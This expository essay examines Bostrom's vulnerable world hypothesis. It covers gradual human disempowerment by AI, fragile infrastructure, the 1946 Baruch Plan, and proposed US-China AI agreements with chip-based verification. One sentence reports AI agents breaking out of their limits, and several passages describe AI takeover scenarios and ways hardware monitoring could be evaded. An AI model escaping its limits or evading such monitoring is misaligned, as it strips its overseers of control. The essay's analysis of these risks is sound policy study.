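Structural risk is therefore the broader category, since it has no minimum level of harm. A structural risk is a Type-2 vulnerability only if the harm could reach Bostrom's threshold. Job losses and lost privacy would have to be much worse than Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe to reach it.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how it could get that much worse. They argue that people could lose control of their civilization even if no AI plotted against them and no system suddenly became much more capable. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because economies and governments can't function without them. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers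 and officials, and the soldiers and officials might refuse an order. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would have much less reason to care what people wanted.

Kulveit and colleagues see a partial precedent in states that rely on oil revenue. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens and can ignore them more easily.

Each company faces a choice like the one in Bostrom's private-gain example, but refusing can cost it far more than 1 per cent. Suppose every company in an industry has costs of 95 and sales of 100. Most of them hand much of their work and management over to AI. Their costs fall by 10 per cent to 85.5, and competition lowers prices until the same volume of sales brings in 90. A company that keeps people in charge still has costs of 95, so its profit of 5 becomes a loss of 5. Even if its owners are unusually altruistic, it will go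 out of business and its customers will buy from the others.

Another of Bostrom's Type-2b examples is the "runaway mob", which kills everyone it meets who refuses to join and so keeps growing. Competition is less violent but can have a similar effect, because it removes the companies that refuse to take part.

Governments would feel the same pressure. A country that relied on people for its defence and administration might fall behind one that relied on AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries held back, the most powerful economies could be the ones where people had the least influence. Expectations would speed this up, since students and employers have less reason to invest in a skill they expect AI to take over.

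The obvious remedies may move the problem into politics. A government could tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also use the money to lobby against limits on it.

Most of this matches the definition of Type-2b. Many actors each gain by doing something that slightly reduces human influence, and nobody needs to intend the result. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

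The outcome fits Bostrom's hypothesis less neatly. Suppose the world economy produces 100 today, all of which goes to people as wages or property income. Output then grows to 1,000. People receive 20 per cent of it, or 200, which is twice as much as before, while AI systems direct the other 800 towards purposes that people did not choose. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. GDP has risen tenfold and nobody has died, so the outcome falls far short of Bostrom's ordinary threshold of a 15 per cent death toll or a lasting halving of world GDP.

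If people's share fell to 5 per cent, they would have 50, half of what they started with, and AI companies might outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "absolute disempowerment" for a rich economy in which people struggle to meet even their basic needs. Hunger could then kill enough people to pass Bostrom's threshold, though people would still get no warning from GDP.

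Even the comfortable version might permanently blight humanity's future, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. Relative disempowerment could therefore meet his stricter standard without meeting the ordinary one. Whether it does depends partly on values, since someone who cares mainly about people's welfare may find a rich but powerless humanity acceptable, whereas Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss of potential. It also depends on whether the loss is permanent, and they argue that it is but cannot demonstrate it.

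AI partly resembles ozone depletion and partly resembles warming. Only a few companies build the most capable systems, so governments could regulate them at the source, as they did the makers of CFCs. But the substitute for AI labour is human labour, and a country that insists on human labour gives up more as AI becomes more capable. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to get around a rule grows with the value it sacrifices.

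### Rulers who no longer need their people

In note 48 of his paper, Bostrom had already considered a more brutal version, in which rulers would kill a very large part of their own populations to keep power or gain resources. Today this would usually backfire by causing revolts and wrecking the economy. Those restraints would weaken if a centralized AI police force could suppress any resistance and robots could replace the workers.

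Bostrom counts this as a special case of Type-2a because each ruler is powerful and kills on purpose. Several regimes would probably have to act for the deaths to reach his threshold, since only China and India have that many people.

He also gives a reason for hope. A ruler with such a police force could stay in power without killing anyone, and automation would make it cheap to keep everyone alive. If supporting the population costs 20, it takes a fifth of national income in an economy of 100 but only a fiftieth in an economy of 1,000. This argument assumes that the ruler would spend that fiftieth on people he no longer needed. It also weakens if food and energy become scarcer as AI systems compete for land and electricity, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

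Both accounts assume that governments treat people better when they depend on them, but only the one in note 48 requires someone to be cruel. Removing a murderous ruler would solve that problem, at least in that country, but replacing one company's managers would do almost nothing about gradual disempowerment.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that this kind of account leaves out opposition. He argues that every feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario strengthens the trend, as when companies use money to gain influence and then use that influence to gain more money. In real societies, he argues, people also notice what is happening to them, interpret it, organize and fight back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

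Kulveit and colleagues can reply that competition limits that choice. They cite Dafoe, who argued that people may be free to make uncompetitive choices for a time, but that economic and military rivalry constrains what happens in the long run. People who make such choices may lose out to rivals.

Events in 2026 give Jedlička's objection some support. OpenAI paused training after its agents broke out of their limits, and Anthropic's chief executive asked for legal restraints on his own industry. But OpenAI was reacting to visible accidents. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and hire its staff may never have an accident that makes the news, and its customers may notice only lower prices.

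Timing matters even more, because people can strike, vote and refuse orders effectively while others still need them, which is also when they may have the least reason to. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. This resembles the delayed warming in Bostrom's example, where the damage becomes obvious only after most of it is unavoidable. If wages fell early instead, resistance would probably come sooner and have a better chance of succeeding.

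Another reply is that people would still own the companies and could live on the profits. Kulveit and colleagues point to the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but lost much of its power to entrepreneurs. Those entrepreneurs were also people, however, and many aristocrats remained wealthy. The example shows that owning property does not guarantee influence, but it gives little evidence about whether humanity as a whole would lose influence.

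Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely any of this is. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal judgement in 2024 was that there is an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. They also propose measurements that could provide better evidence, such as the share of GDP that goes to workers and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

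Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval, as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank, so he does not conclude that the future is safe. If he is right, gradual disempowerment is less likely, but a violent conflict over AI may be more likely.

### A world that becomes too fragile

David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) adds a fifth vulnerability to Bostrom's four. Humanity might draw only white and gray balls from the urn and still collapse, because each invention makes society depend on more things that can fail.

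He gives farming as an example. A traditional farm needed a family, draft animals and a blacksmith, and could often borrow from its neighbours when something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, computer chips and remote servers. If the servers fail, a dairy farmer may not know what supplies he has and may be unable to feed his cows. Many farms use the same services, so the farms can all fail together.

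If a system needs all of its parts and they fail independently, its chance of failing rises with their number, just as the chance of at least one attack rises with the number of states that might launch one. If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the system's chance of failing that year is about 10 per cent with ten parts and 63 per cent with a hundred.

If each of the hundred parts has an independent, equally reliable backup, the chance of failure falls from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if all the parts and their backups also rely on one shared service with a 1 per cent chance of failing, it doubles to about 2 per cent.

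Manheim lists several developments that would refute his hypothesis. New technologies might favour robustness over efficiency in every critical system. The world might become rich enough to easily afford spare capacity, or people might get much better at finding weak points before they fail. Modern computer networks are already robust, but he notes that engineers had to design them to withstand the faults they expected.

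People currently compensate for many technical failures by improvising. Automation removes those people from the process, which links Manheim's concern to gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues, however, describe an economy that keeps running but stops serving people, while the economy Manheim describes stops running, which could easily pass Bostrom's ordinary threshold.

Part of the fragility has a Type-2b cause. A company that drops its backups saves money and passes some of the risk on to everyone who depends on it. But some weak points are hidden, and even perfectly coordinated governments could build a fragile system without realizing it. By Bostrom's test, a disaster caused by a hidden weak point would be bad luck and closer to Type-0.

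Keeping people who can run essential systems by hand would reduce both dangers, since they would provide a backup and retain some bargaining power. But employing them raises a company's costs every year, so it has a reason to lay them off unless its competitors must employ such people too.

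## The Baruch Plan and the case for global governance

Bostrom's remedy for Type-2 vulnerabilities is to create an authority that can make rivals take the same precautions. A company would find it easier to keep backup staff, a country to cut its emissions, and a developer to wait until its AI is safe, if their rivals had to do the same. Governments seriously discussed such an authority in 1946, when the United Nations debated whether to hand the dangerous parts of the world's atomic industry to an international agency.

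### Why Bostrom rejects the alternatives

The VWH predicts devastation only if technology keeps developing and the world stays semi-anarchic, so Bostrom asks which of these conditions people could change. They could stop inventing, alter human motives, police individuals far more effectively, or govern relations between states.

A complete halt to invention would need the cooperation of nearly everyone on Earth, and Bostrom thinks the resulting stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Giving up particular inventions is more realistic. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making nuclear weapons easier to build. Even a month's delay can help if somebody is working on a defence. But in his altered Cold War no defence is coming, and a state that gives up a first-strike technology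 on its own may face a rival that has it.

Changing motives is more promising for Type-2a vulnerabilities than for the other types, but Bostrom still expects it to provide only very partial protection. A friendly government can lose power, and fear can drive most governments to attack even when hardly any of them want to.

Bostrom expects little from unilateral caution. Appeals for restraint don't change the incentive to take risks whose harms fall on other people. Risk assessment helps only if somebody acts on it, and it can spread dangerous knowledge.

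Bostrom's answer to Type-1 vulnerabilities is surveillance. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. This might stop a lone bomb-maker, but it would not stop a first strike, because the government running the system would be the one launching it. Bostrom says better surveillance might help states check that others are complying with an arms treaty. But he finds it equally plausible that, without reliable ways to settle international disputes, stronger domestic control would make war more likely, as he thinks it may have done in the past.

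### The "trivial" solution

Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make the solution to a safe first strike "trivial", because a global authority could forbid all states to use the technology destructively. It could order all nuclear weapons dismantled and carry out inspections, as intrusive as necessary, to make sure that nobody rebuilt them. It could also keep some nuclear weapons of its own in case a state tried to rebuild.

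Strong global governance would prevent a first strike partly by definition, since Bostrom defines it as the capacity to ensure cooperation between states on vital security matters "even where there are very strong incentives to defect". The hard part is creating an authority with that capacity, and Bostrom acknowledges that he says little about the difficulties.

Bostrom argues that civilization needs global governance to have a *general* ability to survive whatever technologies it invents, but he does not claim that every vulnerability requires it. The nuclear stand-off, for example, probably became more stable when missile submarines went to sea, without any world government. Global governance would be insurance against cases in which nobody can build an equivalent of the hidden submarine.

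Bostrom describes two routes to global governance. States could create powerful joint institutions, or one superpower could become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. Either would suffice for the purposes of the VWH, and the authority would not have to limit itself to legitimate means. It would need to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races and control the most dangerous technologies, but it could let states disagree about nearly everything else.

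Bostrom doubts that governments could wait until a specific danger appeared and build the authority then. Diplomats would have to explain why the arrangement was necessary, negotiate its terms and set it up. One reluctant country could delay them for decades, and by the time it agreed another might have changed its mind. Governments might need the authority soon after people recognised the danger. They might even need it before then, if people denied the danger or if governments could not explain it without revealing how to cause it.

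Bostrom offers the Cold War as evidence that global coordination is difficult. All sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, and the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A greater danger might have made governments more determined, but Bostrom argues that a more dangerous technology could also give states stronger reasons to attack, to stay out of an agreement or to cheat on one.

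The VWH provides a reason in favour of a world authority, and Bostrom considers the strength of that reason roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves open whether it outweighs the dangers of such an authority, and so whether the world should have one.

### An international authority for the atom

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons from national arsenals. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, traces how American officials prepared for the talks. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department consulted a board led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. The board included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

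The consultants started from the fact that making fuel for a power station and explosive for a bomb involves mostly the same steps. If each country ran its own plants and merely promised not to build bombs, inspectors would have to follow the material from the mine onwards and judge what the operators intended. The consultants thought this would take a great many inspectors, whom host countries would resent, and that governments would still suspect each other.

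The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed that an international authority run the dangerous activities. It would mine uranium and operate the reactors that make plutonium, while countries kept the safer work. Any government that mined uranium would then be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would also do research, partly to stay ahead of anyone looking for new ways to cheat.

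The report proposed no punishments. The consultants estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. They expected the other countries to go to war with conventional weapons in that time, because the authority would have no bombs of its own.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch thought a warning was not enough, since he estimated it might last only three months. He wanted violators to be sure of punishment, and he wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, from using their vetoes to escape it. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed sanctions, apparently because they thought them politically unworkable at the time, but Truman approved both changes.

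Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Under it, the United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages, and would give up its bombs when effective safeguards were in place. American officials never said exactly when that would be. In July, Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it. That month, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini.

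Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order on 19 June. States would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. A committee would study how to make sure everyone complied. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's order would have required the Soviet Union to let the authority in early and wait until the end for the Americans to disarm. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm at once and wait for inspections that might never begin. Waiting was risky because a plan could collapse partway through. If a plan has five stages and a 10 per cent chance of collapsing at each, for example, the chance of completing all five is 59 per cent.

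The Soviet position softened a little that autumn. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors in October that their country seemed to oppose any verification, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The bodies would belong to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

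Baruch did not give way on the veto. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates had privately called his clause "unrealistic" when they first heard it. Time's *The Inflexibles* reported that by December even Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were displeased with American inflexibility. Baruch demanded that Gromyko agree within three days, but found that only Australia and Brazil still supported an immediate showdown, and accepted a Canadian amendment that sent the report back to a committee.

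The Commission adopted the report on 30 December, with the ban on vetoes still in it. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, so the vote achieved very little. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

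### Why the plan failed

Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Wilson Center account, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that he followed the talks closely, but does not show that he thought agreement possible or even desirable. He wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

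Gromyko's remark fits two models from game theory. If Stalin wanted the bomb whatever Truman did, the two countries were in something like a prisoner's dilemma, and no wording could have saved the plan. If he wanted it because he expected Truman to keep his, they were closer to a stag hunt, and a believable American promise might have helped. Stalin's early start supports the first reading, but he started after the Americans had built and used the bomb.

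The Americans were hardly more willing to take risks. By April 1946 their army had discharged nearly seven million people, while large Soviet forces remained under arms, so the United States relied on the bomb to make up for the missing troops. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, reports that officials disagreed about the veto but did not consider concessions on the authority itself or on the staged handover. Wu quotes Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had worked on arms control at the State Department, as saying that by January 1947 Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States "naked".

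American officials also thought they had time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, guessed that the Soviets would need 20 years to catch up, and a government that expects to keep its monopoly that long has little reason to make concessions. The government's science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant correctly guessed three or four years.

Wu partly blames a habit of treating a political problem as a technical one. The Americans designed a system that might have worked if everybody had accepted it, but gave little thought to whether the Soviet Union could accept it. Foreigners running Soviet mines and reactors would have seen how weak the country was after the war. In return, the Soviets would have gained protection from a surprise American atomic attack, but they would have had to give up any early attempt to match the American bomb.

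Bechhoefer thought the veto clause gave the Soviets a reason to reject the plan that had little to do with how control would work. In 1947 the Soviets suggested that the control body could make some decisions by majority vote. Wu thinks the Americans may have missed a chance to bargain by not exploring this offer.

The veto probably mattered less than either side claimed. A great power could use it to block the Security Council, but other countries could still go to war over a violation, as the consultants had expected them to. Abolishing the veto would not have made anyone willing to fight a great power. The United States itself was unlikely to accept a general rule against the veto. In 1948 a Senate committee reported that all the great powers would vigorously oppose letting the Council send their troops into action without their consent.

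Some American officials had wanted a different approach. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war until September 1945, suggested including the Soviets in atomic development as soon as possible, before suspicion grew. Nobody can know whether this would have worked. Stalin's programme was already under way, and cooperation might have helped him finish it sooner.

### Refusing, cheating and fighting for control

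Conditions for agreement were more favourable in 1946 than in Bostrom's altered Cold War. Only one state had the bomb, it had only nine, and the two main rivals had just fought on the same side. A technology that made a first strike safe would make agreement harder still.

A state that cheats on a ban gains *G* if nobody finds out and loses *L* in punishment if somebody does. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the state expects to gain from cheating when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, so inspectors deter it only if *p* is at least *G* / (*G* + *L*).

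Six hidden bombs would add almost nothing to an arsenal of 2,000, so the gain from hiding them, *G*, might be 1. If the punishment, *L*, is 10, a 9 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter. In a world with no other bombs, the same six would give their owner a monopoly. If this raises *G* to 50, inspectors need an 83 per cent chance of finding them. Increasing the punishment to 150, in the spirit of Baruch's proposal, lowers the requirement to 25 per cent. But if the cheater thinks there is only an even chance that the others would dare to punish it, the requirement rises to 40 per cent.

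A state that never joins doesn't need to hide anything. Bostrom acknowledges that states might refuse to join or might defect, and says that a future black ball could make both more tempting than they were in the Cold War. He answers that the authority must be strong enough to overcome refusal and defection. This answer covers what the authority would have to do once it existed, but not why states with strong reasons to refuse would help create it.

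Bostrom does not discuss the further danger that states might fight over who controls the authority. They would have a strong reason to seek control of a body that can compel any country and perhaps has the world's only nuclear weapons. Soviet diplomats had a similar fear, complaining that the proposed agency would amount to an international trust dominated by the United States, which could always count on a majority of the votes.

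Suppose that two blocs share control of a world authority and that this is worth 50 to each. Sole control would be worth 100, and living under the other bloc's control would be worth 0. If one bloc thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of seizing control, and would lose 10 in the attempt whether or not it succeeded, the attempt is worth 60 and it will try. If the authority had less power, so that sole control was worth 60 and living under the other bloc's control was worth 40, the same attempt would be worth only 44 and the bloc would keep sharing control.

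Limiting a global authority to the gravest dangers, as Bostrom proposes, would make it less worth seizing. But a body strong enough to disarm a superpower could probably widen its own mandate, and governments would take that into account before joining.

Global governance through a single dominant power has the same problem at an earlier stage. As one state rises towards dominance, its rivals face the kind of shift in power that makes preventive war attractive. Bostrom observes in a note that one state could impose a solution faster than many could negotiate it, and that a state able to do so would already provide a latent form of global governance. He does not explain how a state could reach that position without giving others a reason to attack. Even sole possession of the bomb did not give the United States that power in 1946, since nine bombs could hardly have forced Stalin to admit inspectors.

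Bostrom comes closest to this problem in two other concessions, though neither covers a war over who will run a world government. In a note, he allows that better policing or global governance could in theory make civilization more vulnerable, for instance if surveillance gave leaders so much power that they made more foolish decisions. He also accepts that a harmful ideology or interest group might capture a world government.

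Bostrom advises states to build stronger ways of settling disputes during times of relative peace, when they may have less reason to fear each other. The 1946 talks give this advice mixed support. They began before anyone had a safe first strike, and three years of negotiation were not enough to reach agreement before the Soviet test, which supports his case for starting early. But starting early also let each side hope to do better alone.

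### Objections to a world authority

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom looks for new benefits of governance but treats its costs as already well known, when a fair inquiry would look just as hard for new costs. Hanson also cites the legal warning that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme but unlikely scenarios support more governance and others less, and he thinks it may be very hard to weigh them. He also says he has not seen data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage.

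The complaint about data applies to Type-1 vulnerabilities. Governments have become more destructive. Hanson quotes Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do, but found that the lethality of weapons rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. American officials considered a first strike in 1961, so that scenario isn't far-fetched either.

Hanson's point about the drawbacks of governance is harder to answer. Bostrom warns readers not to take his silence about them as a sign that they are minor, but he does not weigh them. The two men are closer on policy than the exchange suggests, because Hanson also wants to improve governance so that it brings more benefits and fewer drawbacks.

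The most serious drawback of a world state is that it would be a single point of failure. In a divided world, people can flee a bad government, rivals can defeat it, and its citizens can see that their neighbours live better. Bostrom accepts that a captured world government could mean "game over for political progress", since it might never permit experiments that could reveal a better way to live.

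The case for a world authority depends heavily on the risk of nuclear war without one. Suppose a nuclear war counts as a loss of 100, a permanent worldwide tyranny counts as a loss of 200, and a world authority would prevent nuclear war completely. If the risk of war without the authority is 2 per cent a year, the chance of war over fifty years is 64 per cent, and the authority is worth having as long as its chance of becoming a tyranny is below 32 per cent. If the risk of war is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of tyranny must be below about 2.4 per cent. Scholars with the same values could therefore reach opposite conclusions about world government because they disagree about how lucky the world was to survive the Cold War.

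Careful design might reduce the danger of tyranny. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that works only when several independent parties give permission. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could forestall a worse one begun in a panic. The same ideas could apply to a world authority. But requiring several parties to consent creates a kind of veto, and Baruch wanted to abolish the veto because it could paralyse the authority when a great power broke the rules. Safeguards that make it easier to stop the authority from abusing its power may also make it easier for a violator to stop it from acting.

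Another objection is that governments are the source of the danger in a Type-2a vulnerability, so it seems odd to respond by creating a more powerful one. The best reply is that an authority with no rivals would have nobody to fear and so no reason to strike first. It might still mistreat the people it ruled, as a murderous government can today.

The objection is stronger against the other half of Bostrom's programme. He observes that states are improving surveillance much faster than the world is moving towards global governance. If that continues, governments will control their own populations more tightly while still having reason to fear each other, and he thinks this combination could make Type-2a vulnerabilities worse.

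Putting humanity's survival ahead of the security of any one state gives whoever decides what threatens humanity a reason to overrule everyone else. Truman called the American monopoly a "sacred trust", and Wu suggests that American officials may have expected other countries to accept such pledges without question. To the Soviets, the same pledges looked like a defence of the monopoly. But the danger of nuclear war was real, so an appeal to common survival can be both self-serving and correct. This is a reason to give the states that would lose power a say in defining the threat, though doing so would also give them more opportunities for delay.

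Ćirković compares his proposed map of possible technologies to a good mechanic's mental picture of a car. The mechanic cannot describe every part but knows which ones tend to fail. Ćirković presents the map as an addition to Bostrom's programme, not a rejection of it.

A map could help negotiators ban a technology before anyone had invested in it. For first strikes, however, it would also show each government which sensors and weapons it needed to disarm its rivals, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can create hazards of this kind. Governments would still have to agree to forgo those technologies and verify each other's compliance, which they failed to do in 1946.

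Ćirković also worries about totalitarianism. He fears that more surveillance and policing, even if well intended, would radicalize people and so add to the apocalyptic residual, and he wants governments to avoid any policy that makes totalitarian rule more likely. Bostrom can reply that he asks only for the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone opposes, but governments could use the same cameras and police to stop a protest as to stop a bomb-maker.

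Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely. His examples, mainly from biotechnology, include background checks for laboratory staff and better tracking of dangerous materials. He warns that such measures would cover only some of the dangers and might not last, but they do not require any state to submit to a world authority.

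## Agreements between AI rivals short of world government

The United States and China could hold back on AI together without a world government if each expected to do better by keeping an agreement than by breaking it. Such an agreement could be much narrower than the Baruch Plan, which failed partly because neither side would take the first risk. It would have to let each side detect cheating quickly, leave a cheater with little to gain, and protect a side that kept its word from falling hopelessly behind. Quick detection would do much to meet the other two requirements because it keeps a cheater's lead small, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms.

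### When it pays to keep an agreement

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) use a simple model to test whether two rival states would keep a deal of this kind. Either state can secretly break the deal. When the other finds out, it abandons the deal too, and they race until one becomes dominant or a catastrophe ruins both. The catastrophe could be a major war, misuse of AI, or loss of control over it.

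Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, because it preserves the present balance of power and avoids the catastrophe. Winning the race is worth *W*, while losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let *r* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the first side to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Cheating is then worth *W* × (1 − *r*) × *p*, and both sides keep the agreement as long as this is less than 1.

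Aarne and Petrie assume that *W* is at most 1.5. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put *W* between 2 and 10, and a state content with what it had would put it near 1. They also assume that *r* is at least 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, but that estimate also covered futures in which countries cooperate, and it probably left out lesser catastrophes.

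With *W* at 1.5 and *r* at 10 per cent, cheating is worth 1.35 × *p*. Both sides therefore keep the agreement if the first to cheat has less than about a 74 per cent chance of winning. If each side would notice cheating at once, the cheater's chance of winning would be close to 50 per cent, and cheating would be worth only about 0.68. The table shows results for other values.

| Value of winning (*W*) | Chance of catastrophe (*r*) | Highest *p* at which both keep the agreement |
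|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 4 | 10% | 28% |

Halving the risk of catastrophe barely changes the limit, but raising the value of winning from 1.5 to 2 lowers it a great deal. Suppose that a cheat starts with a 50 per cent chance of winning and gains 4 percentage points for each month of undetected cheating. At a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, inspectors would have six months to catch the cheat if winning was worth 1.5, but only one month if it was worth 2. If winning was worth 4, even instant detection would not preserve the agreement, because each side would prefer a race with an even chance of winning.

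In the model, losing the race is no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic, since a government would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing the race were worth 0.3, the 74 per cent limit would fall to 68 per cent.

A state that is ahead may refuse to sign. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, with *W* at 1.5 and *r* at 10 per cent, racing is worth 1.08 to it. It would sign if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17 per cent, or if its rival offered it better terms. The rival expects only 0.27 from a race, so it could accept 0.9 and leave the leader 1.1.

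Overconfidence could rule out even that bargain. Suppose winning is worth 2 and the risk is still 10 per cent. If the leader puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent, it will want at least 1.44 from an agreement. If the other side thinks the race is even, it will want at least 0.9. Together they want 2.34, but the agreement is worth only 2. If they both believed the odds were 80 to 20, they would want a total of 1.8, which the agreement could provide.

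The rivals might also disagree about what to promise. Aarne and Petrie expect the leader to prefer a pledge that its AI will not threaten other countries' survival, which would let it keep developing the technology. Its rival would do better to insist on equal capabilities from the start, because it might be too weak to bargain by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared. Patell and Guest point out that the leader's pledge might not need to be permanent if the rival expected to catch up.

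### What inspectors could see

Chips are the easiest part of an AI project to monitor, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized ones and few factories can make them. Aarne and Petrie propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a "guarantee processor", a security chip that can prove to outsiders what the AI chip has done. It might confirm the size of a training run, or that a developer had run certain safety tests, without revealing the model.

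In one version, the chips only report how they are used. A government that learns of cheating can respond immediately, which keeps the cheater's advantage small, but both sides have huge numbers of unrestricted chips they could use to start a sudden race. In the other version, the chips block forbidden computations, and the rules change only if the members approve, so nobody can leave overnight. But a government that secretly found a way around the restrictions could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked.

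Each side would also have to trust the hardware. If the two blocs could not agree on a single design, each could supply one of the device's two security processors, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors could take random samples from the factory. If they examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 10 per cent chance of catching a batch of 100. Although a hundred chips would be too few to train a leading model, a single compromised device might be enough to steal such a model.

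Older chips would lack the mechanism, so governments would have to find and register them by other means. A government could report some chips missing when it had moved them to a secret data centre. Chips can also measure a computation much better than they can identify its purpose, because the harm often depends on what somebody does with the result.

### A halt led by two powers

The most ambitious proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would stop the race altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already set out a moratorium on dangerous AI development when few people had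 drafted concrete treaties.

The MIRI draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Developers had already exceeded this limit, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, must keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the 10^24 limit.

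Limits on computation alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. In a little over four years, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take only 10^22, few enough that nobody would have to report it. The invention of the transformer, the design behind most language models, provided about two years' worth of that progress.

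The draft therefore also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or undermine monitoring. This is probably the hardest part to verify, because a researcher with a new idea may leave inspectors much less to find than a stock of chips they can count. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies to detect violations.

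By their estimate, a Chinese company might catch up in six months if only the United States halted, and somebody else might catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries did. The draft therefore needs nearly every country to take part. The United States and China would start as the only members of its governing council. They would offer other countries security and access to permitted AI, put economic pressure on those that refused to join, and disrupt their projects if necessary.

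The two leading powers would thus govern each other by consent and all other countries partly by force. For a country outside the council, this would resemble Bostrom's global authority, though limited to one technology. The draft would require less of the great powers than the Baruch Plan did, because they would keep their own facilities and could check each other with their own intelligence agencies as well as shared inspectors.

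Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary, and accept that it would mean giving up useful AI, the American lead and some secrecy. They also say leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a hidden project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The agreement could then collapse because leaders feared cheating, even if nobody had cheated.

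### Making rivals shareholders

Six years after proposing global governance as a remedy, Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, described an arrangement that would leave AGI development to one or more companies. People around the world could buy shares, as could governments, including those the host country regards as rivals. In his example, the company is American, and any one foreign country might own up to 20 per cent of it. Shares with more votes could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

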